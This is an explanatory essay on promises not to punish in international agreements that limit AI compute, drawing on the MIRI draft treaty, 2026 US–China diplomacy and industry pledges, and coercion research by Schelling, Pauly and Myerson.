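# Promises Not to Punish in Agreements That Limit AI Compute

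## What participants are asked to do and what they are promised

Under an agreement to limit AI compute, meaning the chips and processing that train and run AI systems, governments and companies would be asked to use less computing power than they could and to show others how much they have. Few will agree to either if they expect to suffer for it. A non-punishment assurance is a promise, made in advance, not to penalise participants for complying with the agreement.

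A state that joins such an agreement must first declare every AI chip it holds. It may have bought most of them openly but obtained a few thousand through a trading company in a third country, in breach of another state's export rules. Declaring those chips, with serial numbers and addresses, would give the exporting state proof of the breach, but omitting them would violate the new agreement. Before making the declaration, the government will want to know what the exporting state intends to do with the information.

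The case is invented, but similar export rules exist. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

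### Why agreements would count chips

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the number of arithmetic steps that a training run performs. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. An agreement might set a FLOP threshold above which developers need permission or face a ban, and leave smaller training runs unrestricted. Wasil and colleagues expect that any such agreement would need ways to detect training runs above the threshold and unauthorised data centres.

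Governments worry about what an AI model can do, and they would limit training compute as a proxy for that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a long halt to the development of superintelligence, and they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system. But nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training, whereas inspectors can measure compute.

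Chips are also hard to make and, in bulk, hard to hide. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 top-end chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. An agreement can therefore rely on outside detection for large sites, but the assurance matters most for small ones, because the agreement needs their owners to come forward.

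The weakness of this measure is that it becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^23 in two years. Anyone administering a compute limit will therefore want to be able to lower it, so a participant who gives up everything above today's limit can't be sure what the limit will be next year.

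### The obligations in the MIRI draft

The proposal by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, is a full treaty text with specific numbers, which they describe as best guesses for negotiators to revise. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections. The main limits are listed below.

| Activity | What a party to the treaty must do |
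|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibit it, unless the technical body grants a carve-out |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibit it |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report it beforehand, obtain approval and accept monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| Holding a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Keep it in a declared and monitored facility |

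An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit applies to each cluster, not each country, so a state may keep any number of smaller sets of chips outside monitored sites, provided that nobody pools or networks them into a larger one. The figure of 16 fits the training thresholds because, on optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored band but would find it impractical to reach the banned one.

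These limits would constrain AI developers immediately. The ban starts at about a tenth of the compute used to train the leading systems of 2024. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The treaty would not require anyone to delete those models, but the lower limit in the second row would stop their owners from training them much further.

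Participants would also have to disclose information about their chips and training runs. Within 120 days after the treaty enters into force, each party must submit a register of its clusters that gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and count broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. A developer who wants to train in the monitored band must hand over all the training code, give supervised access to all the training data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the premises. A party that discovers a run above the thresholds on its own territory must report and halt it.

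Scher and colleagues considered letting owners volunteer their chips, but rejected the idea because some owners would refuse, and the US and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was hiding something.

In return, private owners keep their data centres and may continue running existing models under supervision. Sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval, while sales to states outside the treaty carry a presumption of denial. Inspectors must protect commercial and state secrets, and checks at sensitive military sites can be less intrusive. Individuals who report violations get the most explicit protection. Parties may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, and must offer them asylum.

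The draft does much to protect whistleblowers but, oddly, offers nothing comparable to a state with smuggled chips. Its first eleven articles, which cover chips, training, research, inspection and disputes, contain no amnesty for a party that declares prohibited hardware, and the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. For a state that keeps to the limits, the closest assurance is a dispute procedure whose stated purpose includes avoiding unnecessary "Protective Actions", the draft's term for coercive steps against dangerous AI activity. The draft focuses mostly on states that cheat, but a treaty also has to work for states that are considering whether to disclose their violations.

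### Pledges and talks in late 2026

No government has adopted the MIRI draft or anything like it. By the end of 2026, there were only voluntary pledges by companies and a diplomatic channel between the two states that matter most.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry should pace the development of its most advanced models. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that an independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory, with access like an employee's while a model is still in development, and that checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Anthropic had committed itself to embedded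 evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI, which he runs, would match the commitment. Elon Musk posted his agreement but did not commit his company, xAI, to anything. The Anthropic and OpenAI pledges cover evaluators' access and do not limit compute.

Amodei's essay also called for blocking chip sales to China, so readers in Beijing will find a request for restraint alongside a plan to preserve the American lead. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry complained about threat narratives and vicious competition. Zhao read the reply as an objection to the framing that took no position on pacing itself. He also expects Beijing to weigh the competitive consequences of any such proposal as well as its safety benefits, which seems reasonable.

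On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page. The signatories endorse four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

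1. controls that track a model's behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what doesn't;
3. outside auditors who check the same thing independently;
4. an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

None of the four limits compute, and the page is not legally binding. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments notes that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls. The former official says any government lawyer would strike both words from an enforceable agreement, because nobody could ever show that a company had violated terms worded that way. The text uses a firm "will"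 only for regular meetings to set standards. Neither law firm's summary lists any promise by the government about what it will do with the auditors' findings.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies that signed the Accord agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. These deadlines are an improvement because an outsider can check in January whether a company has an auditor. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* had reported at the time of signing that Washington was considering whether to give the arrangement legal force, but the December announcement, in CNA's account, contained no penalties.

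The main development between governments was a dialogue that the United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but the American text calls the subject "SI" and the Chinese one "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not propose limiting compute (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

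Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The dispute over chips remained unresolved, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The two presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

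No treaty that limits AI compute is in force, and none is close. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes how governments could, if they chose, place inspectors beside laboratory and data-centre staff. No state has yet declared its chips under a compute treaty, so there is no record of how other states respond. The evidence on whether promises not to punish are kept comes largely from coercive diplomacy, disarmament, and programmes in which firms report their own offences.

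### What exactly the promise covers

A non-punishment assurance is a named party's promise not to penalise a participant for doing a specified thing, or for what doing it reveals. The promise applies only if the participant does that thing, and it covers nothing else, so a state that honestly declares its chips and then carries out a banned training run is not protected from punishment for the training run.

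The two halves of that definition protect against different things. Assurance for compliance protects a participant from giving something up and being punished anyway. Suppose one government threatens another with sanctions unless it stops all training above 10^24 FLOP. If the second government stops and the first imposes the sanctions anyway, the first has broken an assurance for compliance, and the second has lost its training programme and gained nothing.

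Assurance for disclosure covers what the participant lets others learn. It needs separate wording, as the example of the state with smuggled chips shows. Suppose the exporting state promises only that it will not punish anyone for submitting a register. The state with the smuggled chips submits one, and the exporter then imposes sanctions for the smuggling. The exporter can accurately say that it punished an old offence, not the declaration, but the declaring state is still worse off than if it had kept quiet. A promise meant to encourage participants to declare hidden chips therefore has to cover the facts in the declaration as well as the act of declaring. It is harder to decide how much the promise should cover and for how long, because an unlimited promise would reward anyone who smuggled chips right up to the day of signing.

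Of the things often offered in place of an assurance, a reward is the most similar. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting states with access to AI infrastructure, which would leave a member better off than before it joined. An assurance only promises not to make it worse off. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because the difference depends on the baseline used for comparison. If the United States lifts an export control after China accepts a compute limit, an American official may call that a reward, while a Chinese official may call it the end of an unjust penalty. Negotiators who do not agree on the baseline can leave with different ideas of what they were promised.

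A security guarantee is a promise to act, usually by defending a state against others, whereas an assurance is only a promise to refrain from acting. An ally could fully protect a state against invasion and still sanction it over its chips.

General expressions of goodwill are weaker still. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge they were "never going to have a problem". The only condition is that both men stay in office. Nobody could say when Trump had broken this promise, because it doesn't specify what China could do to earn the protection or what penalty the United States would withhold.

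Finally, a participant that holds back may fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. American developers would lose customers and prestige even though no one had punished them, and only limits on their competitors, not a promise of non-punishment, could make up for that loss. Punishment occurs when someone with power over the participant imposes a further loss because it complied, for instance when a government cuts off a country's chip supply after the country has paused and can no longer retaliate.

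### Who is able to punish

The definition refers to a named party because whoever makes the promise is rarely the only one who can do harm. In the smuggled chips case, the exporting state's government could refuse licences or impose sanctions, and its allies could impose sanctions too. The state's legislature could pass penalties that the executive cannot waive, and its courts could convict the trading company based on the serial numbers in the register.

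Even "the government" may mean several people who disagree. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how tightly to restrict chips. After Shenzhen, he played down the disagreement, saying that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions.

Companies also face regulators and private litigants. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies while the White House was celebrating what Trump called self-policing. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and produce documents. A separate government group, the Super Intelligence Force, is examining how existing liability law could apply to AI companies, and its report is due around the start of February 2027. A company whose auditor finds a failed safeguard under the Accord therefore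 has to consider possible action by the FTC and by any customer whose systems the model damaged, as well as by the White House.

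## Why a threat works only with a believable promise

A government that wants others to limit their compute may back the request with a threat, such as sanctions or the loss of chip supplies. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that this kind of threat also needs a promise not to punish those who comply. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) quote his example in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. "One more step and I shoot" can stop people only if they also believe "And if you stop I won't", because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

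Political scientists call a promise not to punish a "coercive assurance" when the party making it is also making a threat.

In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, the game theorist Roger Myerson (2018) expresses Schelling's point as a difference between two probabilities. A threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability that an adversary will suffer the penalty if it misbehaves, minus the probability that it will suffer the penalty even if it behaves well. If a state thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of being sanctioned whether or not it stops a training run, the threat of sanctions gives it no reason to stop.

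Vague threats are a poor way to get states to comply. Myerson accepts that the time and place of a military strike should be a surprise, but wants adversaries to be as sure as possible how the penalty depends on what they do. If a government hints at serious consequences for foreign AI programmes without saying which programmes would face them, it also worries the states that would have complied.

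Promises are easier to believe when the coercer only wants things to stay as they are. Schelling distinguished deterrence, in which a state tells a target not to start something, from compellence, in which it tells the target to act or to stop. A state that deters keeps its promise every day by doing nothing, and the target can see that. A state that compels asks the target to move first. In Schelling's example, a target told to move back a mile has to believe "I won't try again for the second mile". He doubted that anyone could demonstrate this in advance without a long record of keeping such promises. A compute agreement mostly compels, since it requires developers to stop large training runs and open their data centres. Participants can also expect further demands, since the limits will probably have to fall.

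A government can keep a promise not to bomb by doing nothing, but it has to act to lift sanctions that are already in place. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, describes this added difficulty with economic penalties in a policy brief (Pauly (2025), *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*). For example, somebody in Washington would have to repeal or waive American chip controls on China in return for its compliance.

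### The choice after a concession

In the usual account of coercion, a coercer sees something it dislikes and decides whether to make a threat. The target then defies the threat or concedes. If it defies the threat, the coercer carries it out or backs down. If it concedes, there is peace and nothing further to decide.

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, adds a decision to this tree. After the target concedes, the coercer chooses again whether to punish it. The target anticipates this choice when deciding whether to concede. It is therefore comparing two gambles, because punishment may follow either defiance or concession.

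Many scholars left out the last decision because punishing is costly. A state that cuts off chip sales loses the revenue, so it often wouldn't do that to a customer who has just given it what it wanted. But Pauly gives two kinds of reason why it might.

The coercer may have been insincere. Japan kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. Or a coercer may want to make an example of the target. When Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, because he wanted other governments to take note. A government may also want to keep AI chips from a rival no matter what the rival agrees to. Amodei's call to block chip sales gives Chinese officials some reason to suspect this.

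A coercer can also sincerely promise not to punish and then lose control of that decision. It may have tied the same penalty to other demands, its allies or legislature may punish the target on their own, or it may learn something from the concession that changes its mind.

### When compliance pays

Suppose a government must either end its largest training runs or risk losing its supply of imported chips. In the simplest case, its choice depends on four quantities:

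- p, the chance of punishment if it defies;
- q, the chance of punishment even if it complies;
- L, the loss it would suffer from the punishment;
- B, the value of what it gives up by complying.

If the government defies, its expected loss is pL. If it complies, it gives up B for certain and also faces an expected loss of qL. Complying is the better choice when B + qL is less than pL, or equivalently when

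(p − q)L > B.

Myerson's subtraction is the term in brackets. Dividing by L and rearranging gives the highest risk of betrayal the government can tolerate:

q < p − B/L.

With the invented values L = 100, B = 30 and p = 0.8, the government should comply only if q is below 0.5. The table shows three cases.

| p | q | Expected cost of defying | Expected cost of complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
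| 0.8 | 0.1 | 80 | 40 | Comply |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 80 | 90 | Defy |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 90 | 100 | Defy |

Between the second row and the third, the coercer makes its threat more believable and its promise less believable by the same amount. This gains it nothing, because the target still loses 10 less by defying than by complying. The coercer would have done better to leave its threat unchanged and make its promise more believable. With p at 0.8 and q lowered to 0.4, the target would lose 70 by complying and 80 by defying.

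A harsher penalty can make up for a less believable promise, up to a point. If L doubles to 200 in the second row, the government expects to lose 160 by defying and 150 by complying, so it complies even though it thinks betrayal is more likely than not. Pauly likewise argues that when the threatened punishment is more severe, targets accept a bigger risk of being punished after they concede. He thinks this happened in 2003, when Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work after the American invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to assure it of anything. The concession was only partial, and Iran moved the programme underground and into activities it could more easily deny.

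But no penalty is harsh enough if p and q are equal. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". On that view, Iraq would bear the burden of inspections and get nothing in return.

The rule assumes that punishment hurts equally whether or not the target complies, but a state that has already given up its most advanced AI work may be less able to retaliate or recover. If punishment after compliance would cost 150 instead of 100, the highest tolerable q in the first example falls from a half to a third. The rule also treats the government as indifferent to risk, when in practice it may care most about avoiding the worst outcome. Because p and q are the target's beliefs, a coercer that fully intends to keep its word may still face a target that puts q at 0.6.

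The rule also covers only one point in time. Pauly distinguishes the fear that a coercer will never lift its sanctions from the fear that it will lift them and reimpose them years later. Targets worry about both, but he expects the first fear to matter more, because even a few years of relief may be worth a concession.

Finally, the rule leaves out any benefit from joining an agreement, which matters for voluntary arrangements. If nobody threatens a company that stays out, p is zero, and a promise of no punishment can't by itself make joining worthwhile. The company must also gain something, such as better access to chips or matching restraint by competitors. If that gain is worth 40 and the company gives up 30, it should join only if q is below 0.1. This company can tolerate much less risk of a broken promise than the threatened government in the first example.

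### Four reasons why a target refuses

Coercion fails more often than the coercers' strength would suggest. Pauly cites three counts that put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 and 31 per cent. Across countries, the stronger side has got what it demanded 36 per cent of the time. He gives four explanations for failure, which correspond fairly well to the terms of the rule.

| Explanation | What the target thinks | Where it enters the rule |
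|---|---|---|
| Weak threat | The coercer is bluffing, or the penalty is bearable | p or L is too low |
| Shift in future power | Conceding now will leave us weaker in the next dispute | The true cost of conceding is more than B |
| Excessive demand | They are asking for more than the penalty would cost us | B is too high |
| Disbelieved assurance | They will punish us anyway | q is too high |

Pauly uses Czechoslovakia's surrender of the Sudetenland in 1938 to illustrate a shift in future power. It gave Germany the territory it had demanded, along with the fortifications that protected the rest of Czechoslovakia. A state that stops advanced AI training might similarly worry about falling behind its rivals and having less to bargain with the next time they asked for something. Regime change is the standard example of an excessive demand, since no penalty is worse for a ruler than losing power.

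In practice these explanations overlap. Cebul and colleagues treat fears about future power as an especially stark case of the assurance problem, while Pauly separates the two because they call for different remedies. A coercer that has asked for too much can ask for less. A side payment might compensate a state for becoming weaker, but it does little to persuade a state to comply if that state expects sanctions whatever it does.

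The low success rates don't show which explanation is right. Cebul and colleagues mention several that don't involve assurances. The United States is so strong that it can carry out its threats easily, which may make them a poor sign of how much it cares. Adversaries may also misjudge the United States. The political scientist Todd Sechser argues that weak states resist strong ones to build a reputation for toughness, hoping to discourage later demands.

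The best evidence on what happens when leaders disbelieve assurances comes from inside the target governments. Pauly studied the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, using official archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam's meetings. Leaders tended to concede when they came to believe the promise, more than when they came to believe the threat. There are only four cases, and Pauly judged how credible each promise had seemed, so another historian might rate some of them differently. Still, the recordings are hard to dismiss, because Saddam had less reason to posture for his own advisers than for diplomats.

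Pauly's wider count of nuclear cases is more encouraging for efforts to limit a strategic technology. In 15 of 21 attempts, coercers got some concession from a state pursuing nuclear weapons. The count includes partial and temporary concessions, and Pauly does not treat the success rate as evidence for his theory. But the rate suggests that states will sometimes bargain over a programme they regard as vital to their security.

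### How a stronger threat can weaken the promise

Pauly's central claim is that coercers face an assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable also make the matching promise less believable. In the simplest example, a state with more military power can carry out its threats more easily, but it can also more easily punish a target that has complied, and the target can do less about it. In the rule, military power raises both p and q, so whether it helps depends on which rises more.

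The same thing can happen when a coercer recruits support. A president who wants sanctions to look certain may ask Congress to write them into law. The threat is then more believable, but the president may no longer be able to lift the sanctions alone.

Myerson similarly argues that weak countries usually have trouble convincing others that they will fight, while strong ones have trouble convincing others that they will hold back. He therefore thinks a reputation for obeying international rules on the use of force is most valuable to the most powerful state. The United States has given little attention to such reassurance in its official strategy. Pauly found thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances in its National Security Strategy documents from 1987 onwards.

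Pauly used to state the dilemma more cautiously. In his doctoral thesis (Pauly (2019), *Stop or i'll shoot, comply and I won't*), he proposed that the credibility of threats and of assurances "do not always correlate", and contrasted this with earlier work that implied a trade-off. His more cautious version seems safer, because a coercer can do some things that strengthen its promise without weakening its threat. Cebul and colleagues think building a reputation for restraint is one of them.

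A state earns such a reputation by keeping the agreements it obtains under pressure and leaving alone those who complied. Cebul and colleagues give two reasons why this should reassure the next target. The coercer will want to make other demands in future, so it has something to lose by cheating. Its record also suggests that its aims are limited. Their example is Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then bound Germany into a series of treaties, which they credit with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for decades. (France, which had lost Alsace-Lorraine to him, was less reassured.)

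A record of broken promises does not always prevent an agreement. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after receiving assurances from the United States and Britain, and in 2011 their air power helped rebels overthrow Muammar Qaddafi. Iran still agreed to limit its own programme in 2015. But the United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Pauly writes that Iran was then no longer willing to strike a new bargain. Perhaps governments can overlook a promise broken to someone else more easily than one broken to them. If so, the history of chip controls between the United States and China will matter more to a compute agreement than either government's record elsewhere.

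Restraint is also harder to prove than resolve. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three reasons:

1. A state that is growing stronger may behave well now because others constrain it, so its good behaviour says little about what it will do once they can't. Growing strength makes its threats more believable.
2. Reassuring gestures often leave even an honest state more exposed, so honest states hesitate to make them and become harder to tell from dishonest ones. A state that really is willing to fight can often show it at little cost to itself.
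3. Observers may not know which issue explains a friendly act. A state might relax chip controls because it accepts a rival's progress in AI, or because its chip makers want the sales. In a dispute over a demand, states have reason to be open about what they care about most.

The first reason applies fairly strongly to AI. If one country keeps a lead in chips while another limits its training, the leading country will be making promises while expecting to face fewer constraints later. Yoder concludes that reassurance faces obstacles that shows of resolve do not, but he does not conclude that it is impossible.

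### Testing the theory on a fictional crisis

The effects of power and a good record are hard to separate in historical cases, so Cebul and colleagues tried to separate them with a survey experiment in March 2018. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans and registered their hypotheses beforehand.

Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. American experts explain that this phrase means provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

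The researchers then randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China was the stronger military power in the region, and others that the United States was. All respondents read that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam in 2020 by dividing a group of islands. Some were told that China had kept to the deal for the five years since, and the rest that it had recently pressed Vietnam for more.

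Respondents answered as if they were advising the government. They rated how likely China was to contest the American military presence if the United States refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so later even if the United States conceded. The two ratings measure beliefs about the threat and the assurance, and correspond roughly to p and q. Respondents also chose one of four responses to the demand, ranging from accepting it to rejecting it at all costs.

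The table gives the average effect of each fact, in points on the answer scales, after adjusting for characteristics such as party, education and age.

| What respondents judged | Effect of China being stronger | Effect of China having kept its deal |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of China's assurance (five-point scale) | −0.213 | +0.351 |
| Credibility of China's threat (five-point scale) | +0.451 | −0.068, not statistically significant |
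| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.198 | −0.246 |

As the theory predicts, Chinese military superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less so. A record of restraint made the assurance more believable and had no detectable effect on how believable the threat was. The researchers estimate that this record made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

But power still helped China overall. Respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China, because its strength added about twice as much to the credibility of its threat as it took from the credibility of its assurance. This is awkward for a strict reading of the assurance dilemma, since here the coercer gained from being more threatening. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the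 threat much more believable. They suggest that a coercer whose threats everyone already believes would gain less from extra power and might lose more. That is plausible for the United States, but they did not test it.

The researchers also tested whether the overall benefit of power masked a harmful effect. Using a statistical method that splits an effect into separate paths, they estimated that Chinese superiority made respondents more willing to resist to the extent that it weakened the assurance. The estimate was statistically significant, but the method assumes that no unmeasured factor influenced both respondents' trust in China and their willingness to resist. The researchers concede that they can't rule one out.

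The experiment has other limits. Its respondents were members of the public, and governments may reason differently. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to think further ahead and so to care at least as much about assurances. They also found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. The researchers tested only one scenario, which was about islands rather than technology or inspections, and the target was a superpower. A small state that depends on imported chips might react differently to a stronger coercer.

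The two facts also explained little of the variation in people's willingness to resist. Neither accounted for as much as 2 per cent of it on its own. Including all the personal characteristics brought the figure to about 10 per cent, so most of the difference between people who would resist and people who would concede remained unexplained. This does not cast doubt on the average effects, because the researchers assigned the facts at random.

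Respondents also learned about China's record from experts who stated it as fact. Real governments argue about who kept an agreement, so a record of restraint probably reassures people less outside a survey.

### Promises made in public

A leader without a long record might try to make a promise believable by making it in public. If voters punish leaders who break their word, the leader has a reason to keep the promise. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. They developed the idea mainly to explain threats, but it could apply to promises too.

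Suppose a rival state has declared its chips, and a president would gain 10 points of domestic support by imposing sanctions on it anyway, but would lose 4 points from lost trade. Sanctions would leave the president 6 points better off, so the president imposes them. Now suppose the president has publicly promised not to impose them, and would lose another 8 points by breaking the promise. Sanctions would then leave the president 2 points worse off. If the rival knows this, it can lower its estimate of q.

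Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus built a formal model of crisis bargaining that relies on this kind of penalty. Two sides dispute how to divide something, and the stronger side, the challenger, may fight if it doesn't get enough. As Cebul and colleagues summarise the model, a public assurance can help settle the crisis by reducing the smallest share the challenger would accept. It has this effect because the challenger would then suffer a penalty for demanding more. According to Pauly, Kydd and McManus recommend such assurances where war would otherwise follow.

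Public assurances are not always worth making. Yoder, summarising formal work on threats and assurances, says that assurances help when the target would otherwise attack first because it fears later demands it could not accept. This requires that what is in dispute is itself a source of power, so that giving some of it up weakens the target, and that the challenger would rather limit its demands than fight. Compute fits the first condition quite well if advanced AI turns out to matter as much militarily as governments think.

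The main doubt is whether voters would turn against a leader who breaks a public promise. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for such audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders avoided clear commitments and kept excuses ready in case they had to back down. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said. Snyder and Borghard studied threats, but both findings are also reasons to doubt public promises. A president who wanted to penalise a state for its chip declaration could say that the sanctions were for something else, and voters who disliked that state might not object.

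Myerson expects voters to be especially willing to forgive broken promises of restraint. Voters can see why their country must carry out its threats, but they often regard a leader who reassures an adversary as weak. He suggests that people naturally trust their own government and so overlook how much foreigners distrust it.

Some survey evidence supports this. *Backing out or Backing In?*, an experiment with respondents in the United States and other countries, found that leaders lost support when they broke a promise to stay out of a conflict, but lost more when they made a threat and then abandoned it.

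Part of what earlier surveys counted as a penalty for a president's inconsistency may have been a judgement about whether military intervention was wise. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) describes a survey in which some respondents were told that the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. These respondents thought less of a president who had stayed out from the start, so a president who threatened to intervene and then backed down lost less support by comparison.

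Pauly reports that democracies and autocracies succeed at coercive diplomacy at similar rates. If audience costs were a large advantage, democracies should do better, since their leaders answer to voters, though Pauly notes that dictators also have rivals waiting for them to look weak. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, however, estimates that these costs differ between countries, depending partly on whether the press is free and how leaders can lose office. If so, a public promise would be more believable from some governments than from others.

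If an American president promised not to punish China for what its chip register revealed, many voters would dislike the promise from the start. Breaking it might do the president little political harm, and could even be popular. The president could make breaking it somewhat more damaging by naming the penalties and offences the promise covered, because it would then be harder to claim that new sanctions were about something else.

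## One penalty serving several demands

A president who has promised not to sanction a country over its chip register can still sanction it over something else. A government that expects this has little reason to hand over the register. It may suspect that the president always meant to punish it and is using the register as an excuse. Or it may believe that the president does want the register, but still expect the same sanctions over a hacking or trade dispute.

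### Demands made as a pretext

A government that has already decided to attack may still find it useful to negotiate. Pauly points out that talks can hide preparations for war, because troops gathered at a border look much the same whether they are there to support a demand or to invade. Talks also let the attacker claim that it tried everything else first. Any concessions the target makes weaken it, which can make attacking it more attractive.

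Some threats come with no demand. When someone asked a senior official in the Bush administration what Iran should learn from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the official replied, "Take a number." Iran could not tell from this what it would have to do to avoid an invasion.

A target can't observe a coercer's motives, but the precision of the demand is some evidence of them. A government that wanted an excuse to keep a rival short of chips would do better to demand "responsible AI development" than an end to training above 10^24 FLOP, because the rival could show that it had met the second demand. Precision doesn't prove sincerity, though, since the coercer can add another demand later.

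### Entangled and separate demands

Pauly uses a diagram to explain what happens when a sincere coercer has several complaints. It shows two issues, A and B, which could be a nuclear weapons programme and human rights abuses. Demands are entangled if both issues lead to the same punishment or the same pair of punishments. A target that gives way on A then still faces every punishment it faced before, because of B. Demands are separate if issue A leads only to punishment A and issue B only to punishment B. Giving way on A then removes punishment A, whatever happens with B.

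Thomas Schelling had noticed the same thing at home. His children ignored his anger if they could see that he was "mad already".

Separating demands also gives the target some evidence that the coercer is sincere. The coercer has to change its policy, decide which demand matters most, and disappoint the people who care about the others. A government looking for an excuse to punish would be less likely to do this. But sincere governments often fail to separate their demands too, because they mostly threaten rivals with whom they have many disputes, and because interest groups press them to keep every demand attached to the strongest penalty available.

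New disputes can also arise after a deal. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in South Korean banks in exchange for five American detainees. Iran released the detainees in September, and the money went to Qatar, which was to oversee it. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas, the Palestinian organisation that Iran supports, attacked southern Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again.

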